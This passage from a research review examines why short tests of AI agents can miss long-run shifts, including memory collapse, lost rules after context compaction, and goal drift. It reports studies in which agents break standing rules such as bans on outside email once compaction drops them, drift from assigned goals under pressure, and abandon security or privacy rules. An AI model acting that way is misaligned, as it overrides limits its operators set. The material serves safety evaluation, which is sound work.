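with p = 0.001, which makes it 0.00002 at step 20 and 0.0009 at step 10,000. A laboratory could run 5,000 chains of 20 steps and still have a 39% chance of seeing no harm. The rule of three would then put the hazard below 0.00003, a thirtieth of what the agent eventually reaches.

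*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much retained progress matters in tests of dangerous multi-step tasks. In one example, an AI agent must pass four milestones, and evaluators have tested it ten times at each without a success. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results give 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% over 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, they support the same bound for only ten attempts. An agent with a persistent memory is closer to the case where progress is kept.

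Their guarantee also requires that the agent never does better in deployment, whatever its history, than it did from the evaluators' prepared starting points. This is a strong assumption for an agent that has rewritten its memory thousands of times, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues say that the test doesn't check it.

### A memory that shrank by 99% in one rewrite

*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) contains the clearest published example of an abrupt shift in an agent's memory. The agent was tested on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and used Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method in which the model keeps a file of useful strategies. The model rewrote the whole file at every step.

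At step 60, the file contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut the file to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any accumulated file. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

The paper reports that the model tends to compress the file into much shorter summaries as the file grows large. If so, the chance of collapse at each step rises with the file's age, and short chains would rarely encounter a collapse. With even growth, the file would have had only about 1,500 tokens at step 5. However, one collapse in 61 steps can't establish how the chance changes, since it is compatible with a constant chance anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.09 per step. An example chosen as an illustration may also be more dramatic than the average run.

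Zhang and colleagues regard collapse as a risk of any method that lets a model rewrite everything at once. Their alternative keeps entries separate, asks the model for small changes, and uses ordinary software to merge them. OpenClaw limits how many entries a nightly consolidation can remove, which would probably also have blocked the rewrite that caused the collapse. Such safeguards work even if nobody knows about the hazard.

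Token count also showed the shift much more clearly than accuracy did. The file lost over 99% of its length, but accuracy fell by less than ten points, which an experimenter with few test questions could have mistaken for noise.

### Rules that disappear in compaction

Compaction can cause a shift that even the size of the memory doesn't reveal, because an otherwise good summary may be missing a single sentence. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how often agents break a standing rule after compaction removes it. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The agent did a long stretch of harmless work, then received a request that it could not fulfill without breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address.

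Seven models faced nine such tasks three times each, for 189 sessions per condition. No agent broke the rule while it was visible. After one compaction, agents broke it in 30% of sessions. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5, 4% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and zero for GLM-5.1. In sessions that never contained the rule, agents carried out the same request 47% of the time, so a single compaction removed well over half of the rule's effect.

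Chen traced the effect to the missing rule. In 81 compacted sessions, agents broke the rule in 40% of the 63 cases where judge models found that the summary had dropped it, and in none of the 18 where the summary had kept it. With only 18 such cases, the true rate could still be as high as 15%. In a more direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary without it, and never when Chen restored the rule to the same summary. Conversation length did not explain the violations, since GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule throughout an uncompacted session of 5,900 tokens.

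GLM-5.1's good result depended on which model wrote the summaries. It broke the rules in 53% of sessions when DeepSeek wrote them, whereas every agent stayed at 13% or below when GLM-5.1 did. Changing only the model that summarizes an agent's context after testing may therefore change how well the agent follows rules.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Safety tests that cover only such norms would miss most of the increase.

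The sessions in *Governance Decay* used deliberately tight compaction. When Chen lowered the length limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. Real summaries are often longer, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) finds similar losses in 44 real coding sessions. Users in those sessions had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries that followed dropped 6.2% of the instructions on what to build, 35.9% of those on how to work, and 36.8% of those on what to leave alone.

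The main difficulty for a short experiment is timing. If an agent has a 200,000-token window and each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first compaction comes at around step 100. A 20-step chain fills only a fifth of the window, so the hazard from compaction is zero throughout. Fifty clean chains would put an upper limit of 0.003 per step on the hazard, but at step 100 it could be a hundred times higher. Later compactions add to the risk. In Chen's repeated tests, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds.

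The shift may also stay hidden after it happens. An agent whose memory no longer contains the ban on outside emails behaves as before until someone asks it to send one. If that request comes three weeks later, the record will show an abrupt change in behaviour on a day when the agent's memory did not change. Chen's remedy is to keep the rules out of compaction and reinsert them word for word afterwards, which adds about 47 tokens. In the main tests, this brought violations back to zero.

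### Forecasting from near misses

An experimenter who has seen no shifts may still have seen near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use near misses to forecast how language models will behave across many more queries than anyone has tested. They estimate the probability that a query produces a given harmful response, even if it is tiny, and look at how the highest such probability grows as the number of queries increases.

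The method transforms each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line. This is the shape that extreme-value theory predicts for one common class of distributions, known as Gumbel. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third. On a straight line it shrinks by a third again for every tenfold increase in queries:

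| Queries | Exponent | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 0.017 |

An experimenter who has run 1,000 queries without getting a harmful response can forecast that one query in 100,000 will produce one nearly 2% of the time.

In tests with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for as many as 90,000. Their forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases, and in 86% when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. On multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, the forecast probability was off by 0.05 on average.

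This improves on the rule of three, which uses only the length of a clean record. To apply it to a chain, an experimenter would need a graded score for every step, such as the share of the memory that a rewrite deletes. If the worst rewrite in 100 deletes 10% of the memory and the worst in 1,000 deletes 20%, the experimenter could estimate how rarely a rewrite would delete 99%.

That estimate assumes that large losses come from the same process as small ones, which may not be true of context collapse. Editing a file and summarising it are different actions, so the size of a model's usual edits doesn't show how often it will summarise the file instead. With only ten points in the fit, the experimenter may also not have reached the part of the distribution that matters, a limitation Jones and colleagues list for their forecasts.

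They also assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when the distribution changes. A chain almost always violates this assumption, because each step's input depends on everything before it. A thousand rewrites of a 1,500-token file may be enough to forecast the worst of a million such rewrites quite well, but they are of little use for predicting the first rewrite of an 18,000-token file. Tail extrapolation helps with rare shifts, but not with shifts that happen only in old or full memories, unless the experimenter starts from such a memory.

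### Early-warning signs

Ecologists have tried another approach, which is to look for signs that a system is becoming easier to push over. The best-studied sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer and longer to recover from small disturbances. In the notation of saturating convergence, the carry-over coefficient φ creeps towards 1 as the pull towards the resting point weakens. The half-life of a deviation and the variance around the resting point, σ²/(1 − φ²), both rise:

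| Carry-over coefficient | Half-life in steps | Variance, in multiples of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

An experimenter could therefore disturb an agent slightly every so often, for instance by putting a misleading note in its memory, and time its recovery. If the recoveries grow longer, an abrupt shift may be approaching.

*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews where such signals work. They require conditions to change slowly, so that the resting point loses its pull gradually before it vanishes. In laboratory experiments, yeast and cyanobacteria recovered more slowly as researchers moved them towards collapse. Warning signs also appeared in a whole lake after researchers added a predator, with a neighbouring lake as a control. In all three cases, the researchers already had good reason to expect this kind of collapse.

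Other results are mixed. Boettiger and colleagues describe a simulated food chain in which the top predator dies out with no earlier change in the variance of any population, and another model in which variance falls before a collapse. In *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system*, a physical experiment, variance rose before the transition as expected, but the correlation between neighbouring measurements fell instead of rising. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in systems with many interacting parts, warning signs may appear only very close to the tipping point, possibly too late to be useful.

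False alarms are common too. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identifies classes of systems that always show the warning signs but never tip. When shifts are rare, even a good warning signal would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose the chance of a shift is one in 10,000 at each step, and the signal precedes every real shift but also goes off by mistake at 1% of steps. Over 10,000 steps, the developer would get about 100 false alarms for each real one.

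Short chains also make a rise in φ hard to detect. An experimenter must estimate φ at least twice to see it rise from 0.80 to 0.95, and simulations by Krone and colleagues showed that estimates from ten or twenty points are far too low and too noisy for that.

#### Tests on AI agents

Gupta and colleagues tested whether changes in an agent's memory come before a decline in its accuracy. They chose 14 statistics in advance, most of which measure how similar or crowded the stored entries are, and computed them for 805 saved memories from 13 memory methods. None gave a reliable early warning. The most promising one changed a median of 50 tasks before accuracy fell, but with 14 statistics tested, this could easily have been chance. Only 18 series showed a detectable change in both that statistic and accuracy, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

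When applied to the runs of 5,000 crafting tasks, classifiers trained on these memories raised false alarms in 57% of decisions about memories that showed no collapse. They detected the failure of the memory that had outgrown the model's input limit in only 18% of decisions, even though it had already happened. None of the 14 statistics measures recovery from a disturbance, so critical slowing down in agents remains a separate question.

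One warning rule has detected collapses in advance during model training. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers rewarded agents for predicting what would happen next, and some agents collapsed into behaviour that was easy to predict and useless for the task. The researchers used four collapsed runs to build the rule, which gives a warning when an agent's choices have become less varied, its predictions are at least 95% accurate, and its episodes run almost to the maximum length. The rule detected three further collapses 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. Three detections out of three are still compatible with a true detection rate of 37%.

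The two results differ mainly in how much the researchers knew beforehand. The training rule checks for known symptoms of one failure, using thresholds from runs that had already failed that way. The memory statistics were meant to warn of any decline. *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) supports the more specific approach. In three simulated environments, agents switched sharply from reliable work to collapse, and their picture of the world usually deteriorated before their first invalid action, so checking only whether actions were valid would have missed the warning.

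#### Shifts that come from outside

A sudden outside shock can move a system to a new state even when its pull towards the old one has not weakened. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) calls this shock-induced tipping. Boettiger and colleagues give the example of lakes that switch between high and low levels of an invasive water plant because of regular floods. Measurements taken before a flood contain no sign of the coming switch, because its cause has not yet reached the lake.

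Random fluctuations inside a system can also cause an abrupt shift without warning. One study of 25 abrupt climate changes during the last ice age found no slowing down in the ice-core record beforehand and concluded that random fluctuations had caused them, though other researchers dispute this. Slowing down would show when a system has become vulnerable to smaller shocks, but a large enough shock can shift a system that has not become more vulnerable.

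For a deployed agent, outside shocks include the model replacements and changed defaults described earlier, as well as a user's first request of a new kind. An agent might recover from every small disturbance within three steps for 5,000 steps, and still recover as quickly an hour before its developer installs a different model. Neither the recovery times nor the extremes of its past behaviour would indicate how the new model will interpret the old memory.

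## What runs of a hundred updates or more have found

Anyone with a record of several hundred updates can use the first 20 to predict the rest, then compare the prediction with what happened. For agents that rewrite their own memories, the prediction would often have been wrong about the direction of change.

### Memories that help and then harm

In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of past attempts at a task. The models turned the records into written lessons and kept revising the lessons as more records arrived. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of simple science experiments, each update covered four attempts. Agents that used the lessons improved until about step 20, then got worse through step 100. This happened at every memory size, and some agents ended up worse than an agent with no memory.

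In WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent completed 64% of 50 test purchases with lessons from eight examples, but 20% with lessons from 128, the same as with no memory. The difference is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Agents that read the raw records instead of lessons maintained their performance much better as the number of examples grew.

None of the three simple patterns would regularly produce a rise followed by a fall, but two convergences at different speeds can. Suppose good lessons eventually add 20 points to a score and settle quickly, with a carry-over coefficient of 0.8. Errors in the lessons eventually cost 30 points but build up slowly, with a coefficient of 0.99. After t steps the score has changed by

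20 × (1 − 0.8ᵗ) − 30 × (1 − 0.99ᵗ)

| Step | Change in score |
|---|---|
| 10 | +15.0 |
| 20 | +14.3 |
| 100 | +1.0 |
| 400 | −9.5 |

The real resting point is 10 points below the start, but up to step 20 the curve looks like saturating convergence to a point about 15 points above the start. The numbers are invented, but a flattening curve in a real experiment could hide a slow loss in the same way.

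Zhang and colleagues also tried stronger agents. They ran OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on four recent models and let it freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory. They tested it on ARC-AGI Stream, a series of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule behind a few examples.

| Model | No memory | Best score | Score at step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
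| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models' scores rose and then declined. Claude Sonnet 5 still finished eight points above its score without memory, GLM 5.2 finished level with its own, and the other two finished ten points below theirs.

Some of this decline comes from measuring against the best of many noisy scores, which is usually a lucky one. Later scores will tend to be lower even if nothing has changed. If each score comes from 50 puzzles, as in the same team's other tests on this benchmark, GPT-5.5 gained one puzzle and then lost six. The falls of 22 points for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are harder to explain this way.

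#### Puzzles the model could already solve

In another experiment, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it had solved without any memory. It then revised its lessons after each puzzle, with the correct solutions available every time. After ten rounds, or 190 updates, it solved 10 of the 19. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the share of puzzles it failed, but the published curve ends at 52.6% solved.)

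The choice of puzzles may explain part of the fall. On a larger set of 33 puzzles, GPT-5.4 without memory solved every puzzle at least once in ten runs, but in an average run it solved only 58.5%, or about 19 of the 33. If the team picked the original 19 because the model had solved them in a single run, the model would probably have failed some of them on a second attempt anyway.

The ten repeated runs give better evidence. The last column follows from the other two.

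| Memory | Solved in an average run | Solved at least once in ten runs | Success rate on those puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 33 of 33 | 58.5% |
| After one pass | 55.1% | 22 of 33 | 83% |
| After ten passes | 38.5% | 20 of 33 | 64% |

After one pass, average accuracy had barely changed, but the model now failed 11 puzzles in all ten runs and solved the other 22 more reliably than before. An experimenter who looked only at the average would have missed this early loss. Over the next nine passes, the model began failing only two more puzzles in every run, but it became much less reliable on the rest, which the first pass gave no reason to expect.

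### What the controls show about rewriting

The records were sound, so the problem must be what the model did with them. When Zhang and colleagues had a model summarise all the records at once, the lessons worked far better than when it revised them batch by batch. In ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, batch-by-batch revision lowered scores by 17 to 38 points. On the 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 still solved everything with a memory built in one go, even after the team refreshed that memory 50 times.

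The most informative control took the update apart. GPT-5.4 processed the same puzzles in the same order for 400 steps, under different restrictions.

| What the model may do at each update | Accuracy at step 400 |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
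| Keep the raw records and write no lessons | 76.6% |

About 80% of the loss Zhang and colleagues measured comes from chaining, although they call rewriting in place the most damaging single component. The gap between the first row and the last is 33.4 points. Banning rewriting alone recovers 6.8 of them, and hiding the old lessons, which breaks the chain, recovers another 20. The remaining 6.6 points come from condensing each record once, which is probably the only loss a one-step test would have found.

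The team also ruled out prompt length alone as the cause of the decline, since padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than four points. Automatic prompt improvement recovered part of the loss, mainly through instructions to the model to distrust its memory.

Changing the memory software doesn't reliably help either. The team tested seven published memory systems, including the one designed to prevent context collapse, and each fell from its best score in at least one setting. This is weak evidence of decline, since a noisy score can fall from its peak by chance, but none of the seven clearly avoided the problem.

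A good memory got worse when a weaker model kept revising it. GPT-5.4 wrote lessons for ALFWorld, and the much smaller GPT-5 nano then repeatedly revised them from the same records. Three other models that used the lessons did steadily worse, sometimes with large drops between checks. The memory may have been moving towards the quality that GPT-5 nano would have produced by itself, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-5.4 would have made its own lessons worse.

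Some benefits also take longer than 20 steps to appear. When the agent could choose what to keep, it needed 71 steps and 568 examples before its store covered all six types of puzzle. Agents with this choice mostly kept raw records and wrote few lessons. Over 400 steps, they generally solved more puzzles than agents that had to write lessons every time. A 20-step comparison would have ended before the better policy's store covered every puzzle type.

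The choice of test questions can also hide the damage. When the agent practised one type of puzzle repeatedly, it kept solving the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations. An experimenter who used the same questions throughout would have seen steady scores and might have concluded that the memory had stabilised.

### Facts lost over 50 sessions

In the main AgingBench experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the first eight sessions contain all the facts the agent must later recall. Sessions 9 to 50 then add related and confusing material. The 200-session runs vary one difficulty at a time, such as how often a fact changes, so the general curves end at session 50.

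| Memory system | Model | Facts recalled at session 8 | Facts recalled at session 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the model manages itself | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 92% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | GPT-6 Luna | 90% | 87% |
| Search over the raw history | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 69% |
| Repeated consolidation | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 91% | 8% |
| Repeated consolidation | GPT-6 Luna | 49% | 2% |

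At session 8, Claude Haiku 5.5 did almost as well with consolidation as with its own notes. By session 50, its memory was nearly intact with its own notes, while with consolidation it was nearly useless. A somewhat longer test might have revealed the difference. If recall under consolidation fell at a constant rate, about 94% of it survived each session, and accuracy would already have fallen to about 45% by session 20.

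Search over the raw history fails differently, because the facts remain in storage but similar entries crowd them out of the search results. The agent rarely says that it can't find the answer, and increasingly gives a value that belongs to someone else, so its replies still look complete.

#### A new model takes over the memory

In the replacement tests, a new model took over maintaining the memory at session 30, while the original model kept answering the questions. Memories that store raw history or separate extracted items lost almost nothing. Most memories that rewrite themselves moved towards the level the new model reaches on its own.

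When GPT-4o mini took over notes from GPT-6 Luna, the notes had lost 18 percentage points more of their facts by session 50 than in the paired run without a replacement. When GPT-6 Luna took over from GPT-4o mini, the notes had lost 21 points less than in the paired run. Results varied widely between simulated histories, with standard deviations of 25 and 30 points, but with 18 histories in each direction, both averages are about three standard errors from zero.

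Switching to a newer model can also make memory loss worse. When Claude Haiku 5.5 took over a consolidating memory from Haiku 4.5, the memory lost 64 percentage points more of its facts, probably because Haiku 5.5 condenses more drastically. In runs where Haiku 5.5 managed the memory from the beginning, 88% of the facts were gone by session 50, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5. Thirty sessions under the old model showed no sign of this loss, but a separate run under the new model would have predicted it fairly well.

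### A system prompt rewritten 101 times

An agent can forget facts without changing its values, and vice versa. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) examines what models say they value when they write their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before every conversation.

Each run began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it in test conversations, and then either adopted it for the next round or declared that no further change was needed. Six models each completed three runs under each of three instructions (to do whatever they liked, to make themselves happier, or to make themselves better), for a total of 54 runs.

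| Model | Runs in which the model stopped by choice | Chain length, shortest to longest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 1–10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 1–7 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 6–20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 3–20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 4–20 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 2–101 |

Stroganov capped these runs at 20 rewrites, except for one GPT-4o run, which he extended to 101. A technical limit ended three of Grok-4's runs at 18 or 19. Models could also end their own runs, so an early stop doesn't show that the prompt had settled. Claude Opus 4.5 often stopped after one or two rewrites, and its prompt might have kept changing if it had continued.

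Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most runs of every model, and they were already there in the first prompt. For these values, the first prompt would have predicted the last quite well. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception or power-seeking. But Stroganov classified the meaning of only the first and last prompts and searched those in between for keywords. In 22 of the 54 runs, the keywords for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty disappeared at some point.

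The finding that values last through more than 100 rewrites rests on the single GPT-4o run. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words for most of the run, while about 30% of the distinct words were new in each rewrite. If words dropped out at random at that rate, fewer than 3% of the originals would survive ten rewrites. The value words lasted, perhaps because the model produces them again in each rewrite. Stroganov also directly asked five of the models about their values. Each model's final prompts resembled its own answers more than any other model's, though by small margins. Griffiths and Kalish's theory would predict something similar, in which each chain returns to what the model already tends to say.

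Other features took longer to change. When GPT-4o was told to make itself happier, it still described itself as an AI after three or four rewrites, but it had dropped every such reference by the tenth. Under the same instruction, GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 400 words to as many as 2,813 and were still growing at the cut-off. Gemini 3 Pro cycled loosely through personas. In one run it was the Gardener at steps 5, 11, 15 and 20 and the Weaver at steps 10, 14 and 19, so comparing only steps 5 and 20 would have shown little change.

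#### Stated values and behaviour

Stroganov stresses that these findings concern what the prompts say, and that a model can keep the vocabulary of a value without acting on it. In the study's one test of behaviour, GPT-4o compared answers written under the old and new prompts for 20 of its own rewrites. It judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and all 20 times its verdict changed when the order did. Stroganov takes this to mean that the rewrites made no detectable difference.

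If the answers were equally good and the judge chose at random, its verdict would flip only about half the time. It flipped 20 times out of 20, which suggests that the order of the answers largely decided the verdict. If so, the test would have missed small differences.

Those small differences can add up, as the imperceptible errors in the handaxe copies did. The audit compared only neighbouring versions, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's changes added up too. Comparing answers under the first prompt with answers under the hundredth would have shown this.

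Claude, one of the models in the study, also helped to write the paper, which Stroganov discloses as a possible source of bias.

### Goals over 100,000 tokens

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep to an assigned goal in contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. An agent ran a simulated investment fund and had to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it held. In the hardest version, it first pursued profit for up to 64 trading quarters as a means to that goal, then had to notice when to return to cutting emissions. The team scored the next ten quarters, during which clients and colleagues sent messages pressing the agent to keep pursuing profit. The longest runs therefore had about 74 steps, despite their length in tokens.

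All four 2024 models drifted further after longer profit phases, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's investment choices showed no drift in any of 240 runs. Those runs contain 2,400 scored steps, so by the rule of three, its chance of a wrong investment could still be as high as one in 800 per step, or about 12 wrong investments in 10,000 steps.

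The agents failed more often by not acting than by taking the wrong action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right shares after the switch but often kept the shares it already owned in polluting companies. A developer who watched only its new purchases would have thought it had returned to its goal.

To test whether length alone caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. For most models, drift was much lower than after a real profit phase of the same length. When they filled the phase with meaningless replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. The models seem to have been imitating their own past behaviour, though the team calls the evidence only suggestive. If so, the number of past actions is a better measure of exposure than the number of tokens.

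Newer models did much better in the same simulation. All those tested in *Inherited Goal Drift* kept to the assigned goal for 30 steps under pressure, apart from minor fluctuations. The researchers then gave them a 30-step record in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, though their own 30-step runs had given no warning of this. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal, but in a longer version with a change of goal, only GPT-5.1 did so consistently.

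All the 30-step takeovers continued the same GPT-4o mini record, so a different record might have misled different models. In a second simulation, where the agent decided the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered. These results are still compatible with those from the takeovers in AgingBench. A new model that rewrites an old memory pulls that memory towards its own habits, while one that reads an old context in full may pick up the habits in it, and the bottleneck theory would predict both effects.

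Strong pressure can also produce drift well within 20 steps. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a series of 12 tasks under a rule that set one value above another, such as speed above security. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. GPT-5 mini broke the speed rule increasingly often, and by the ninth task it did so in all ten runs. The order of the tasks was random, so harder tasks at the end can't explain the rise.

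The direction of drift depended on what the models already favoured. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 readily gave up a rule that conflicted with privacy but kept to one that protected it. Grok Code Fast 1, however, gave up a privacy rule under pressure. Saebo and colleagues used small codebases and rules that forced a simple either-or choice, so drift in ordinary work would probably be slower and less visible.

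#### A simulation of months of use

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most dramatic figures for long deployments, but they are projections from a simulation, not observations of working agents. Rath modelled 847 workflows meant to represent 3 to 18 months of use. In the simulation, systems of several agents drifted detectably after a median of 73 interactions, and the success rate of those that drifted badly fell from 87.3% to 50.6%.

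The projected decline speeds up, from 0.08 points on a stability index per 50 interactions at the beginning to 0.19 later. That acceleration follows from the model's assumptions, so it isn't evidence of whether real agents behave this way. Rath also uses each workflow's first 20 interactions as the baseline for measuring drift, so any drift within them counts as normal.

These value and goal studies suggest that a short test can reveal which values a model tends to state and how it reacts to strong pressure. None of them followed a deployed agent for months, and they offer much less evidence about slow changes in behaviour.

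### Bacteria over 50,000 generations

Biologists have a far longer chain, which began in 1988 when Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Researchers have moved a sample of each population into fresh food almost every day since, which allows six or seven generations a day. The changes come from natural selection rather than memory rewriting, but the forecasting problem is similar.

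Over the first 10,000 generations, the bacteria's fitness relative to their ancestor rose quickly and then slowed. A curve with a ceiling fitted well:

fitness = 1 + at / (t + b)

In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski compared this curve with a power law over 50,000 generations:

fitness = (1 + bt)ᵃ

The power law fitted better and has no ceiling, so the apparent levelling-off in the early data was a slowdown. If a is 0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by about 1.26.

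When the team fitted the power law to only the first 20,000 generations, it accurately predicted the next 30,000, while the curve with a ceiling predicted values that were too low. So a short record can support a good forecast if the researcher has the right kind of curve. But that forecast covered a period only 2.5 times as long as the original record, while going from 20 steps to 10,000 means a factor of 500.

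After about 31,500 generations, one of the twelve populations began to feed on citrate, which had been in the flasks from the beginning but which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. Neither curve could have predicted this. The twelve populations had gone through their first 10,000 generations, or 120,000 in total, without such a shift. By the rule of three, the chance of a shift could still have been as high as one in 40,000 per generation, which would produce about 12 shifts across all the populations in the next 40,000 generations. Only one occurred, and restarts from frozen samples later suggested that the chance of a shift in that population had risen over time.

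## Designs that learn more from a limited number of steps

Lenski's team could restart their bacteria from frozen samples. An AI laboratory can easily copy an agent's memory, edit the copy and run the agent from it repeatedly. The laboratory therefore doesn't have to start every chain from an empty memory and wait to see what happens.

### Starting away from the resting point

A pull toward a resting point has very little effect on chains that start there, so an experimenter would need more than 20,000 chains of 20 steps to distinguish a carry-over coefficient of 0.999 from a random walk. If the chains start far from that point, the pull moves their average, which is much easier to measure than a small difference in spread.

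With a coefficient of 0.999, the typical distance of a settled chain from its resting point (its stationary standard deviation) is

σ / √(1 − 0.999²) ≈ 22.4σ

Suppose the experimenter starts every chain two of these distances out, at 44.7σ. Over 20 steps, the pull brings the average chain back by

44.7σ × (1 − 0.999²⁰) ≈ 0.89σ

In a random walk, the average of the chains would stay where it started. Individual chains scatter by about 4.4σ in 20 steps, so the average of 100 chains has a standard error of 0.44σ, half the expected return. About 200 chains would give an 80% chance of detecting the pull. If σ is half a point per step, the chains would start 22 points away and return by an average of 0.44 points.

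It is safer to start half of the chains above the suspected resting point and half below, then measure how much the gap between the groups closes. This design uses the same number of chains and doesn't require knowing exactly where the resting point is. It also cancels any trend common to both groups, such as a model's tendency to make every text slightly more cheerful.

The calculation assumes that the pull is linear, meaning it doubles when the distance doubles, but real pulls may not be. For example, a model might tone down a very rude text at once but leave mild rudeness alone. Chains that start far out would then show a strong pull, even though an ordinary chain would wander freely. A chain that starts far out could also be drawn to a different attractor. Adding a group that starts one standard deviation out can test whether the pull is linear, since a linear pull should bring this group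 back half as far. Because it starts at half the distance, this group needs 400 chains for the same precision.

The experimenter also has to create the distant states rather than pick saved states with extreme scores, because measurement noise alone would tend to make those scores fall back toward the average when measured again.

### Disturbing an agent and watching it recover

A related design changes something in a running agent and compares it with an undisturbed copy. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) defines recovery after k corrective prompts as the share of the disturbance that has disappeared:

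Rₖ = 1 − (distance from the original state after k corrections) / (distance just after the disturbance)

The same measure works without corrections if k counts ordinary steps. A linear pull then gives an average recovery of 1 − φᵏ, which is about half after three steps when φ is 0.8, but only 2% after 20 steps when φ is 0.999. *Agent Identity Evals* sets negative values to zero, which would make chains in a random walk appear to recover on average, even though they move away from the original state about as often as towards it.

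Recovery tests need to run long enough to show delayed failures and slow recovery. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), researchers disturbed agents partway through scientific problems and compared each run with a clean one. For two types of disturbance, 74% and 58% of the failures first appeared at least two turns after the disturbance, when the agent used the affected information. Of the effects that spread beyond the turn where they first appeared, 82.9% were still present at the end. Some of those may have been fading slowly, because any effect that outlasted the problem counted as persistent.

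The effect of a disturbance can persist after the disturbance is removed. Wu and Huang (2026), in *CrystalMem*, cut an agent's memory allowance in stages to a quarter of its original size, then restored it in stages. Performance under four existing memory methods fell to between 59% and 79% of its starting level. It recovered to only 71% to 89%, because the methods had deleted or compressed material they could not rebuild. Under Wu and Huang's own method, which keeps enough of each entry to reconstruct it, performance recovered to 98%.

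There is also a proven minimum loss for any method that either keeps an entry whole or deletes it. If a deleted entry is worth u points of performance and has a probability p of turning up again in later work, the expected loss is at least u(1 − p), summed over all deleted entries. This loss looks like performance settling at a lower level, but that level depends on which entries the agent happened to lose. A short chain with a constant memory allowance would not reveal this.

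#### Restoring an agent's description but not its memory

The *Layered Mutability* experiment applies the same idea to an agent's character. Tallam compared four versions of an agent on five ambiguous tasks, such as whether to install a security patch when the data were incomplete. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers and GPT-4.1 scored them from 1 to 7.

| Description and memory | Bias towards action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Decisive style | Match with current description |
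|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no memory | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
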